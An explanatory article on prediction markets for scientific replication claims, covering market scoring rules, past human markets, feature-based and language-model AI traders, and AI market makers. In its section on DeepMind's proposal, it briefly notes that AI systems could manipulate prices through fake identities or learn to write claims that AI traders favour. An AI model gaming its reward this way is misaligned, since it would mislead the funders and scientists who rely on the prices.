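# AI forecasters as traders and market makers in markets on research claims

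## Research-claim markets and the case for AI traders

A research-claim market is a prediction market in which traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on whether a particular scientific finding holds up when someone tests it again. Onlookers read the current price as a probability. If a contract pays $1 if the finding holds up and nothing if it fails, a price of 70 cents means that traders collectively put the finding's chances at about 70%. The economist Robin Hanson suggested such markets in the 1990s as a way to reach scientific consensus more efficiently and to counter popular but inaccurate beliefs (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields*).

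Researchers have run these markets with real money since 2012, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. Large projects that repeated published studies in those fields found the original result again in 36% to 78% of cases, according to *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023). Repeating every study is impractical, so these fields had reason to want another way to estimate which results would replicate.

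Traders in research-claim markets have so far mostly been academics. Several groups now propose replacing or supplementing them with AI forecasters, which are systems, now usually built on a language model, that give a probability for a claim. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how the markets run.

### From claim to payout

A research claim is a specific statement from a study that a later test can support or contradict. For example, traders could bet on the claim "In this experiment, people who napped recalled more words than people who stayed awake," but "Sleep improves memory" is too vague to bet on.

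Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. Students at the University of Hong Kong were about to carry out a replication of each one, meaning a repeat of the study on new data to see whether its result appears again. For most papers the organisers picked one key result; for eight they named several and said how many had to hold. They also fixed the criterion of success in advance: an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of data at least that extreme if there were no real effect.)

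Each trader received 10,000 points, worth $50, along with the original article, the replication plan and a short summary. Traders bet on a successful replication if they thought the price was too low, and against it if they thought the price was too high. The markets stayed open for two weeks, and an average of 48 people traded on each claim in the December 2019 round and 40 in the September 2020 round. The students' results then served as the resolution, the event or ruling that settles a market and determines what each contract pays. Winners received gift cards in 2020 and 2021.

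The price is a forecast of that one test's result, not of whether the claim is true. A real effect can miss the threshold, especially if the first study overestimated its size, which is common. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments and found effects that averaged 45% of the original size.

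### How the price moves

On an ordinary exchange, a buyer has to find a seller. In a two-week market with forty traders, only a few of whom know the finding well, there may be no seller. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson) proposed market scoring rules to solve this thin-market problem. The logarithmic version, the LMSR, is an automated market maker, a program that always offers both to buy and to sell and moves its price by a fixed formula after each trade. The LMSR set the prices in all four forecasting projects that *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) later pooled.

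For a yes/no claim, let q1 be the number of "will replicate" contracts that traders hold, and q2 the number of "will not replicate" contracts. The program computes a cost function:

C = b ln(exp(q1/b) + exp(q2/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. Only the start and end points matter, so nobody gains by cutting a trade into small pieces, a property that *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, derives from the same formula. The price of the next sliver of a "will replicate" contract is the slope of C with respect to q1:

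p = exp(q1/b) / (exp(q1/b) + exp(q2/b))

The prices of the two contracts always add up to 1, as probabilities should.

Suppose b is 100 points and nobody has traded, so p is 0.5. A trader who believes the claim has a 70% chance buys about 85 "will replicate" contracts, for about 51 points in total, which raises the price to 0.7. If the study replicates, the trader gets back 85 points, a profit of about 34. If it fails, the trader loses the 51 points. Stopping at 0.7 maximizes the trader's expected winnings, because each further contract would cost more than the 0.7 points the trader expects it to pay on average. So the rule rewards traders for moving the price to the probability they believe, at least if they have enough points and care only about their expected winnings.

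The constant b controls liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price far. With b at 10 instead of 100, the same move from 0.5 to 0.7 costs only 5 points. If b is small, one careless trader can swing the price, but if b is large, an informed trader with a modest budget cannot move it much. The operator subsidises the market and can lose at most b ln 2 if trading opens at even odds, according to the general formula in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008). That limit does not rise with the number of traders. Hanson (2007) advertised this feature in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, saying that groups cost no more than individuals, and it is part of why adding a thousand AI traders looks cheap.

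### The record with human traders

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim held, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the claims. Lower is better. A price of 0.8 scores 0.04 on a claim that replicates and 0.64 on one that fails. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that organises replication projects, uses as the baseline in its forecasting competition.

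Human markets do better than that, but not by much. Across the 103 findings that Gordon and colleagues pooled, the closing price was on the correct side of 0.5 for 73%, and the correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.58. Traders were too optimistic, pricing the findings at 0.63 on average when 49% replicated.

Results were somewhat worse for the 28 replications from Hong Kong. Sixteen (57%) succeeded, against an average price of 0.70. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to strong. The price was on the correct side for 18 studies, while betting that every study would replicate would have been right for 16. The Brier score was 0.22. Quoting 57% for every claim would have scored about 0.245, but nobody knew that rate beforehand. Chandrashekar and colleagues, who did not preregister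 their analysis, urge caution because the sample is so small and see markets more as a complement to replications than a substitute.

Trading itself may add less than one would expect. The Hong Kong organisers surveyed the same traders for their probabilities beforehand, and the average answers scored 0.24. In the pooled data, survey answers correlated with outcomes almost as well as prices did. The p-value printed in the original paper takes even less work to obtain, and it also predicts replication. In the pooled data, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28%. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market whose organisers set the opening prices from p-values. The opening prices were on the right side for 76% of the claims, and the closing prices for 69%. The gap is small enough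 to be noise, but there is no sign that the traders improved on the opening prices.

Still, even when a market's probabilities are rough, it can sort claims well enough to help a funder with a limited budget choose which studies to replicate. Holzmeister and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on 41 studies, then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. 83% of the top group replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom group.

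New hypotheses look harder to predict than replications. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a study of a social science programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had 39 people bet on 22 previously untested hypotheses and found little evidence that they could predict the results. The sample was small and the tests were of an unfamiliar kind, but the traders also had no p-value from an original study to guide their bets.

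### Why human markets stay small

The first difficulty is finding traders. In the first Hong Kong round, 136 people signed up and 64 traded; in the second, 88 signed up and 50 traded. Traders need enough training to judge a methods section, enough interest to do it dozens of times, and some money.

On a larger scale, DARPA's SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) set out to put a probability on 3,000 claims in monthly rounds of about 300. According to *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), only about 100 of the claims would go through a direct replication, and contracts on the rest would pay nothing to either side. The prize pool of roughly $9,000 a round came to $900 for each claim expected to resolve, but $30 for each claim that needed a price. Traders started each round with 300 points, or about one per claim. Under that market's settings,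 a trader who spread the points evenly could move a price of 0.5 by about a third of a percentage point. Any substantial correction therefore needed either many traders per claim or traders who skipped most of the claims.

Traders get their money only when the replication is done, and a replication often needs far more participants than the original study did (3.5 times as many, on average, in Holzmeister and colleagues' project). SCORE's markets opened in 2019, but the pandemic delayed the replications, and in 2021 Gordon expected them to finish in 2022. In Penn State's *Scientists tap AI betting agents to help solve research reproducibility concerns*, Sarah Rajtmajer, who leads work on AI traders at Pennsylvania State University, called human markets "expensive and slow" and said, "It just doesn't scale."

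### More papers than anyone can check

The number of research claims is growing faster than the pool of reviewers. According to the Center for Open Science, researchers worldwide produced just under 4 million publications in 2000 and over 10 million in 2024.

Recent growth is steeper. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 028* that arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields post papers before journal review, received about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and about 40,400 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026) adds that the September 2026 total was double that of two years earlier, and that submissions in the AI category had grown more than sixfold over the same period. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month because its moderators were struggling to keep up (Gault, 2026). It still received 42,000 submissions that month,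 according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the spare hours of volunteers. This objection has force for research evaluation generally, even if one supports the cap.

Journals report something similar. Submissions to journals that use ScholarOne, a widely used submission system that Dahl runs, were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, after 17% growth the previous year (Dahl 2026, *Is Growth Always Good News*). Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers that editors rejected without sending them to reviewers rose by 72%, while decisions of all kinds rose by 43%. Dahl thinks AI-assisted writing is a plausible cause of part of the surge, but says that how much cannot be determined from the data.

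Growth also varies by field. The economics blogger paulgp found that, between 2022–2024 and 2024–2026, annual growth in new arXiv papers rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics, but stayed at 18% in machine learning. Economics is one of the fields where people have run replication markets, so the doubling at arXiv overstates the pressure there. The arXiv total also includes many proofs and software results that nobody would check by recruiting a new sample of participants.

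Even so, human traders would struggle to cover the volume of new research. Gordon found that about 90% of the improvement in accuracy in the pooled markets came within the first 69 trades on a claim. Making 69 trades on one claim from each of October's arXiv papers would take about 2.9 million trades in a month, whereas Holzmeister and colleagues' 162 traders made 4,412 trades in total.

### The proposal, and what could go wrong with it

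An AI trader can read papers without fatigue and price a claim in the time it takes to process the paper. The Penn State group began with simple trading programs that bet based on features of a paper, such as its statistics and its authors' institutions. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a more ambitious version in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They observe that AI is driving the cost of producing a hypothesis towards zero, while laboratories, materials and patients stay scarce. In their proposed "synthetic scientific prediction markets", AI critics would stake computing credits or tokens on whether an idea is sound and feasible. The prices would help decide which of millions of untested hypotheses to test experimentally.

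The case for AI traders depends largely on the assumption that they make different mistakes. A market price can be more accurate than the typical trader because people's mistakes differ, and those in opposite directions partly cancel. Forty traders built on the same language model may all overrate the same claim for the same reason. Their errors then don't cancel, and the price will be about as wrong as any one of them, even though it appears to reflect forty opinions. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger cognitive monoculture and make their proposal conditional on safeguards against it.

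It is also unclear whether these markets can do without human traders. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside feature-based programs and report that the mixed markets matched or beat the program-only ones, except in marketing and education. They tested only five studies in each field, and their programs did not read papers the way a language model does. If human traders do make a real and lasting contribution, keeping them would bring back much of the expense.

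DeepMind's proposal is about the hardest case, where AI systems write the claims as well as price them. Such claims have no published p-value and no earlier test, much like the 22 hypotheses whose outcomes DARPA's human forecasters failed to predict accurately. A model may also overrate text like its own. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone who stands to gain from a high price could use many agents under false identities to push it up. Even without fraud, if developers use the price as a reward in training, a system can learn to write claims that AI traders like, whether or not the claims are true.

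## How an AI trader turns a paper into a trade

An AI trader has to put a probability on a claim and then decide how many contracts to buy at the current price. Researchers have published two designs for estimating the probability. The older one, from Penn State, compares a paper's statistics and publication record with those of papers that scientists have already tried to replicate. In the newer one, a language model reads the claim and searches for evidence about it.

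### The Penn State market

The Penn State group calls its system a synthetic prediction market, meaning a simulated market in which every trader is a program. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for research claims. Software first reduces each paper to 41 numbers, called features. Seven are statistical, such as p-values, the sample size and the number of hypotheses tested. Thirteen describe the paper's references and citations, five its authors and six its journal. The last ten are labeled "semantic", though seven concern the purpose of citations and three record funding and subject area.

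These numbers place each paper at a point in a 41-dimensional space, where papers with similar features lie close together. Each trading agent has a home in that space, at the position of one training paper whose replication result researchers already know. If the home paper replicated, the agent only ever buys "will replicate" contracts, and if it failed, the agent only buys "will not replicate" contracts. When a new paper comes up, the agent values its contract with a formula from Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets*:

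v = σ(α(1 − Σ θj(xj − hj)²) + w(p − p0))

Here xj is the new paper's value for feature j, and hj is the home paper's. The weight θj sets how much a difference in that feature counts, and α sets how sharply the value falls with distance. The w term adjusts the value as the price p of the agent's contract moves away from its opening level p0, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose α is 3 and w is 0. Then v is 0.95 for a paper identical to the home paper, falls to 0.50 at the distance where the weighted sum reaches 1, and soon approaches zero beyond that. The agent therefore buys only inside a region around its home, shaped like a stretched sphere. It buys one contract at a time, if it has the cash and v exceeds the cost by a set margin, which was 10% in Nakshatri and colleagues' experiments. The region shrinks as other agents push the price up. In this example, it extends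 97% of the way to the distance where v is 0.50 when the contract costs about 0.50, but only 77% when it costs about 0.70.

If w is positive, a rising price makes the agent value its contract more, which partly offsets the shrinking. If w is negative, the agent stops buying sooner. Nakshatri and colleagues show that when a paper lies near the edge of two opposing agents' regions, the agents can take turns buying and the price can cycle forever. Real runs end when time or cash runs out, so the closing price for such papers depends partly on when the market stops.

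A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, chooses the weights. It starts with several randomly set agents for each training paper (five in Nakshatri and colleagues' experiments) and runs a market on every training paper, with contracts paying 1 if they match the known result. For each training paper, it then keeps the three most profitable agents and replaces the other two with recombined and mutated versions. Rajtmajer and colleagues repeated the cycle for 50 generations. An agent always holds the right contract for its home paper, so useful selection depends on its trades on nearby papers. An agent whose region is too wide buys the wrong contract on nearby papers and loses money.

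Nakshatri and colleagues prove that with enough agents, such a market can reproduce the known results of any finite set of papers, as long as no two papers with identical features had different results. The market can therefore memorise the results of old replications, but the proof does not show that it can predict the result of a new one.

Few agents trade on any one paper. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of about 35 out of 1,080. Many papers attract no trades because no agent's home position is close enough to them. Rajtmajer and colleagues' market priced only 68 of 192 papers. Declining to price unfamiliar papers is sensible and improves accuracy on the rest, but a funder would have no forecast for almost two-thirds of the list.

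Thin trading also makes the market fragile. In their 2022 simulations, Chakravorti and colleagues added traders that always bought the wrong contract. With one such trader per thousand ordinary agents, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from between 0.65 and 0.84 to below 0.35 in all ten markets, probably because many papers attracted no other trader and the added trader set the price alone.

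### What the features leave out

None of the 41 features records whether the experimenters assigned participants at random, whether the comparison group was fair, or whether the measurement was relevant to the claim. Two experiments with the same sample size, p-value, journal and type of author look alike to these agents, even if one has a flaw that any competent reviewer would spot.

Rajtmajer and colleagues' prototype scored only the main claim in the abstract, using features of the whole paper. The 2026 system that Chakravorti and colleagues ran extracts features for each claim, but the author, journal and funding features are the same for every claim in a paper. Several other features count citations, which is a weakness in a tool meant for screening new research, because a new preprint has none.

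The 2026 agents trained on 402 replications. Their designers tuned the regions partly by watching how many agents traded. If the regions were too small, nobody traded, and if they were too large, every agent traded on every paper and the papers became indistinguishable. The tuned agents still distinguished only weakly between papers. When they traded without people, their closing prices on 30 test papers all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, although 13 of the 30 findings failed to replicate.

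One advantage of the design is that its prices are easy to audit. The trading record shows which agents bought, and each agent's home shows which past replication its purchase is based on.

### The language-model forecaster

A language model can read the methods section. *AIA Forecaster*, by Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes the best-documented pipeline for turning that reading into a probability. The pipeline is built for yes/no questions about politics, economics, technology and similar topics, so using it on research claims would mean adapting it. The claim about naps and word recall can serve as an example.

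The model needs a question that includes the test that will settle it, such as "Will the planned replication find that people who napped recalled more words, with a p-value below 0.05?" It also needs the replication's planned sample size, which affects the chance of reaching that threshold.

**Searching.** The model chooses its own search queries, reads the results and decides what to look up next. Search greatly improves forecasts on news questions. On 64 live prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the model did without search. Replication results seldom depend on recent news, so the model would look for earlier replications, critiques and reanalyses instead, and the gain could well be smaller.

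**Setting a base rate.** A base rate is how often similar cases have turned out "yes". The AIA Forecaster's model looks it up during its research. The company FutureSearch, which runs a similar pipeline on questions from the prediction exchange Kalshi, gives the job to one of six research agents. If the original nap study had a p-value of 0.004, the pooled replication record would give a starting estimate of 74%. The model might then go lower because the study was small, or higher because another laboratory had found the same thing.

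An AI trader can forecast the same question several times, because runs of the same model differ. One run may miss a key document, and another may settle on the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues used ten independent runs, each with its own searches, and got most of the improvement from the first five.

**Reconciling the forecasts.** Alur and colleagues found that when a language model read all ten forecasts and tried to write a better one, it did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They instead used a supervisor that looks for points on which the runs disagree, such as the correct base rate, and searches again to settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average only if it rates its own confidence as high. On 498 test questions, this extra work lowered the Brier score only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.1125.

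**Recalibrating.** Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged towards 50%. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model estimated a weekly chance of about 0.13% that anyone would break a certain swimming record, yet still shaved its forecast that the record would survive the month from 98% to 97%, to be safe. The last step corrects for this by stretching every forecast away from 0.5:

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), with a = √3 ≈ 1.73

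If the ten nap forecasts average 0.62, the formula turns that into 0.70, and it would turn 0.38 into 0.30. Alur and colleagues took the value of a from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their test questions, which makes their reported improvement (from 0.114 to 0.108) more believable. Moving a forecast away from 0.5 can help only when the raw forecast is on the correct side of 0.5.

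*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer systems that keep a memory between questions. One of them, ForecastCompass, stores two separate sets of lessons, one about which factors predicted an outcome and one about its own calibration, and updates both when a question resolves. Another replaces its accumulating search results with a short running summary and a current probability. Nobody has yet tested whether systems with such memories cope with changing conditions better than a fixed model does. They would also learn slowly about research claims, because so few replication results come out each year.

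All this is cheap compared with human markets. FutureSearch puts its cost at about 60 cents a question. At that rate, pricing one claim from each of the 42,000 papers arXiv received in October 2026 would cost about $25,000. However, reading a technical paper carefully might cost more than researching a news question.

### From a probability to an order

A probability is not yet a trade. Suppose the program has arrived at 0.70 for the nap claim, which can be called its belief, and that the LMSR has b = 100 and a current price of 0.50. Moving the price from p0 to p takes

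b ln[(p/(1 − p)) / (p0/(1 − p0))] contracts

and costs

b ln[(1 − p0)/(1 − p)] points.

To reach 0.70, as in the earlier example, the trader buys 100 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 84.7 contracts, for 100 ln(0.5/0.3), or about 51.1 points. It expects 0.7 × 84.7, or about 59.3 points, back, for an expected profit of 8.2 points. Stopping earlier or later makes that profit smaller:

| Price at which the trader stops | Contracts bought | Cost | Expected payout | Expected profit |
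|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 28.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 59.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 97.0 | 5.4 |

So the LMSR price reveals the trader's belief only if the trader sizes its order this way. A program that follows a fixed betting rule can move the price to a value that doesn't match its belief.

A program that buys 100 contracts whenever its forecast is above the price can overpay. With a forecast of 0.55, it would pay 62 points for contracts worth an average of 55 by that forecast, and it would push the price to 0.73. Anyone reading that price would think the program's forecast was much higher than 0.55.

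The Penn State rule errs in the other direction. An agent that values its contract at a constant 0.70 and requires a 10% margin stops after 56 contracts, with the price at 0.64. It also buys one contract at a time however high its estimate is, so at a price of 0.50, an agent with a value of 0.60 places the same order as one with a value of 0.99. The closing price then depends heavily on how many agents were buying and how often each got a turn. Chakravorti and colleagues (2022) chose single-contract trades to keep the program simple and to stop the agents from overwhelming human traders. Those are fair reasons, but the resulting price is hard to interpret as anyone's probability estimate.

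A trader's budget and caution also limit how far it moves the price. With only 20 points to spend, a trader that puts the claim's probability at 0.70 can raise the price no higher than 0.59. A trader with the same belief and 100 points would stop at about 0.60 if it maximised the expected logarithm of its wealth, a standard way to avoid ruin.

If every program has plenty of points and trades all the way to its belief without considering the current price, the final price reflects only the last trader's belief. Suppose the first program has moved the price to 0.70. A second program with a belief of 0.40 then trades it down to 0.40, and the first program's research has no effect on the final price. Small budgets and small orders prevent this and make the price something like an average, but the operator's choice of limits then determines how much each program's forecast counts. Xu and colleagues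 point out that in AI trading in finance, the same probabilities can earn quite different returns under different rules for sizing positions. They recommend reporting forecast accuracy separately from profit.

### Where the language-model design breaks

Bad evidence is the most obvious danger. Xu and colleagues cite FutureX, a live test of forecasting agents that documented fabricated and out-of-date web pages among the evidence. With research claims, the problem may often be more ordinary. Ten news stories that repeat a press release can look like ten confirmations, and a search can turn up a failed replication of a different study with a similar title. If all ten runs find the same misleading page, averaging their forecasts does not remove the error.

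Trading makes this worse because a trader buys most where its forecast is furthest from the price, which is also where it is most likely to have missed something. FutureSearch ranks questions by this gap. On 26 February 2026, the top question on its list was whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches that month. The market price was 6% and the AI forecast was 45%, with two days of the month left. So late in the month, a gap that wide is at least as likely to come from a bad launch count in the AI's research as from a mistake by the traders. FutureSearch's staff read the research behind large disagreements before taking them seriously, which is sensible but brings back some of the human labour.

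FutureSearch also screens out questions on which other traders probably have inside information. In a replication market, the obvious insiders are the people running the replication. An AI trader that treats every price it disagrees with as a mistake would lose points to them.

The evidence on whether models are overconfident is mixed. Alur and colleagues found hedging, but Xu and colleagues report work on prediction markets in which leading models gave probabilities higher than the observed frequencies, and extra reasoning made the problem worse. The two results involve different models and questions, so both may be right. If so, no single correction will suit every forecaster. Suppose a model gives 0.85 to claims that replicate 70% of the time. If it moved the price from 0.50 to 0.85 in a market with b = 100, it would roughly break even on average. The √3 stretch turns 0.85 into 0.95, and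 a trader who moved the price there would spend 236 points and lose about 26 on average. An operator would need to refit the correction for each new model on resolved research claims, and there are few of those.

A model's written reasoning doesn't offer much of a check on its forecast. Xu and colleagues describe a study of models' internal activations which found that many forecasts are largely settled before the model writes out its reasons, so a persuasive explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its forecast.

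Forecasts can contradict each other because the pipeline usually prices each claim in a separate run. For example, suppose the nap paper also reports faster reaction times. One run gives 0.55 to "the recall result replicates" and another gives 0.60 to "both results replicate". The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the second claim requires the first. If the market prices match these forecasts, another trader can buy "recall replicates" for 0.55 and "not both" for 0.40. The pair costs 0.95 and at least one of the contracts must pay 1, so a trader who knows nothing about naps can make at least 0.05 per pair on trades too small to move the prices.

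Recalibration can introduce new contradictions between forecasts. Suppose a study will find which of three doses works best, and the model gives each dose a probability of 1/3. Moving each forecast away from 0.5 separately lowers it to 0.23, so the three add up to 0.69 instead of 1.

An operator can look for such contradictions before any replication results are available. Xu and colleagues note that forecasters with more contradictions also tend to make larger errors. But they treat consistency as a necessary condition at most and advise against ranking forecasters by it, since a set of probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

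## AI agents as market makers and the cost of liquidity

A program that buys "will replicate" contracts because it estimates they are worth more than their price needs a seller. A market maker fills that role. It posts a price at which it will buy (the bid) and a higher price at which it will sell (the ask), and anyone may take either. It doesn't need a strong view of the claim, because it aims to earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread.

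A market maker can lose money even with a decent forecast, because other people decide when to trade with it, whereas a trader betting on its own forecast loses money when that forecast is worse than the price.

Suppose an AI market maker bids 0.45 and asks 0.55 on the nap claim, with contracts that pay $1. If one person sells it a contract and another buys one, it earns 10 cents whatever the replication finds. If 200 people sell and nobody buys, it takes on inventory risk, because it holds contracts that cost $90 and will pay either $200 or nothing, perhaps a year later. Market makers usually respond by lowering both quotes, which attracts buyers and discourages sellers. An agent that quotes on thousands of claims can also spread the risk, as long as its errors aren't all in the same direction.

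Those 200 people may also have had a reason to sell. If they had heard that the replication was going badly, the market maker bought the contracts it should have avoided, a problem economists call adverse selection.

### Why quotes need a spread

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that adverse selection alone produces a spread, even if the market maker has no costs and competition holds its profit to zero. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, and each buys one unit, sells one unit or leaves. Some know more than the market maker, and others trade for personal reasons, such as needing cash. The market maker can't tell them apart, so it sets the ask at the asset's expected value given that the next customer wants to buy.

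Suppose a claim has an even chance of replicating, 20% of customers already know the result, and the rest buy or sell at random. Then 60% of customers buy if the claim will replicate (all the informed ones and half of the others), and 40% buy if it won't. A purchase therefore raises the market maker's estimate of the claim's chances from 50% to 60%, so it sets its ask at 0.60 and, by the same reasoning, its bid at 0.40. Per 100 customers, it gains an average of 10 cents from each of the 80 uninformed ones and loses 40 cents to each of the 20 informed ones, so it breaks even on average. After a purchase, it moves its bid to 0.50 and its ask to 0.69, so the price gradually incorporates what the informed customers know.

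If half the customers knew the result, the market maker would have to bid 0.25 and ask 0.75. Most people who trade for personal reasons would leave at those prices, which would raise the share of informed customers further. Glosten and Milgrom found that the market can shut down, and that it then stays shut until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way.

Research-claim markets are close to that worst case. In a stock market, people saving for retirement or raising cash cover the market maker's losses to informed traders. Hardly anyone has such a reason to trade a contract on whether naps improve recall, so someone outside the market has to cover those losses.

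### A fixed formula or an agent that sets its own quotes

Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a sponsor pays for liquidity, up to a maximum of b ln 2 per claim (about $69 when b is $100). *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses a market scoring rule for its laboratory markets partly because the rule needs neither uninformed traders nor a strategic market maker. The rule also manages inventory automatically, since each contract it sells raises the price of the next.

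An AI agent that sets its own spread has no limit on its losses unless someone imposes one. If it offers 50 contracts at 0.55, a trader who knows that the claim replicated can buy them all, and the agent loses $22.50. It loses another $22.50 if it repeats the offer. The obvious fix is to raise the ask after every sale. With a limit on total losses as well, the agent would begin to resemble the LMSR.

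An agent can add judgment about the claim. It could start from the published evidence, widen its spread when results are due and narrow it when nothing is happening. A sponsor can get part of this benefit more safely by using an AI forecast to set the LMSR's opening price. For a finding with a p-value below 0.005, for example, the replication record suggests opening at 0.74. Opening at 0.50 with b = 100 would give about 12 points, on average, to the first trader who looked up the p-value. However, opening at 0.74 raises the sponsor's maximum loss to 135 points, which it would reach only if the claim failed.

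A public signal makes every standing quote out of date at once, so the fastest trader can "snipe" it, as Aldridge (2026) describes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. The LMSR can't withdraw its quote. If the replicating laboratory posts its result while the market is open, the first program to read it collects whatever subsidy is left, as a reward for speed. Closing the market before the replication begins avoids most of this. In markets that stay open, the operator could collect orders and clear them in batches. Aldridge objects that batching makes prices react late to news, but a day's delay hardly matters for a claim that takes a year to resolve.

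### What a subsidy buys

A sponsor can work out how much research an LMSR will pay for. A trader who moves the price from p up to q makes b ln(q/p) if the claim holds, and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a loss, if it fails. If q is the correct probability, the expected profit is

b [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula also covers downward moves. With b = 100, p = 0.50 and q = 0.70, it gives the 8.2 points in the earlier example. The money comes from the sponsor, who in effect pays for the correction.

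A forecast is worth making only if this profit covers its cost. The table compares an AI forecast that costs 10 cents with an hour of an expert's time, valued here at $100. Contracts pay $1, and trading opens at $0.50.

| Correct probability | Expected profit per $1 of b | Smallest b for the AI forecast | Sponsor's maximum loss | Smallest b for the expert | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
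| 0.55 | $0.005 | $20 | $14 | $20,000 | $13,800 |
| 0.70 | $0.082 | $1.22 | $0.84 | $1,215 | $842 |
| 0.90 | $0.368 | $0.27 | $0.19 | $272 | $188 |

The sponsor must hold the maximum loss in reserve but expects to pay less. With the smallest b, the expected payment equals the cost of the research, 10 cents or $100.

The reward for correcting a price grows roughly with the square of the correction, so moving the price by 5 points earns about a sixteenth of what moving it by 20 points does. An expert who suspects that a price is slightly off therefore has almost no reason to spend an hour checking. An AI forecaster can afford to check many more claims, which is the best economic argument for using one.

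These figures are minimums because a trader pays for research before knowing whether it will justify changing the price. If half of the trader's searches lead to no price change, b has to double. The trader also earns the expected profit only if its forecast is right. If the true chance is 0.50 and b = 100, a trader that moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 loses an average of 8.7 points to the sponsor.

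Claims that never resolve are a bigger problem. In the SCORE programme, about one claim in 30 was due for a direct replication. If the operator refunds all trades on the others, b has to be 30 times larger, or about $36, for the 10-cent forecast to break even. The sponsor still expects to pay only 10 cents for each claim priced, because it pays out on one in 30. But the trader has to put up $18.60 per claim, which ties up about $56,000 over 3,000 claims to earn an expected $300. A year's interest on $56,000 at 5% would be $2,800.

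AI agents can respond to this kind of cost. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes pilot simulations in which agents built on GPT-5.2 could trade or put their money elsewhere. Agents told to be cautious rarely traded, and the experimenters dropped them from the study. A science market can avoid much of the problem by lending traders points, as SCORE did. It could also draw the claims for replication and refund trades on the rest as soon as trading closes.

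### Why identical agents don't trade

Suppose one AI agent has moved the price to 0.70, and a second agent with the same belief arrives. It values each contract at 0.70, but it would pay more than that to buy and receive less to sell. The KL divergence between its belief and the price is zero, so it cannot expect a profit and does not trade.

The LMSR therefore pays for a piece of information once, however many agents have it. If a thousand copies of the same model each spend 10 cents researching a claim with b at $1.22, they spend $100 in total to win 10 cents. Raising b a thousandfold would make the research worthwhile for all of them, but the sponsor would then pay $100 for information that cost one agent 10 cents. A second trader can still earn money if it brings new information. With b = 100, an agent whose extra evidence justifies moving the price from 0.70 to 0.80 expects to earn 2.6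 points.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result, the no-trade theorem, in 1982. If rational traders start from the same beliefs and have no other reason to trade, private information will not make them trade with each other. Someone who offers to sell at 0.60 presumably has information that the contract is worth less, so the offer is a reason not to buy. Glosten and Milgrom cite the theorem to explain why their model needs customers with different personal reasons for trading. The LMSR avoids this problem because the sponsor is willing to lose money. Once traders have collected the available subsidy, the theorem applies to them again.

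Copies of a model can still trade if their forecasts vary from run to run. Suppose half the runs forecast 0.66 and the other half 0.74, with b = 100. Each time an agent with one forecast follows an agent with the other, it trades about 38 contracts and moves the price by 0.08. This can continue until the agents run out of points, and an onlooker might take the heavy volume as a sign that the market is well informed. Different models fall somewhere between copies and independent traders, depending on how strongly their errors correlate.

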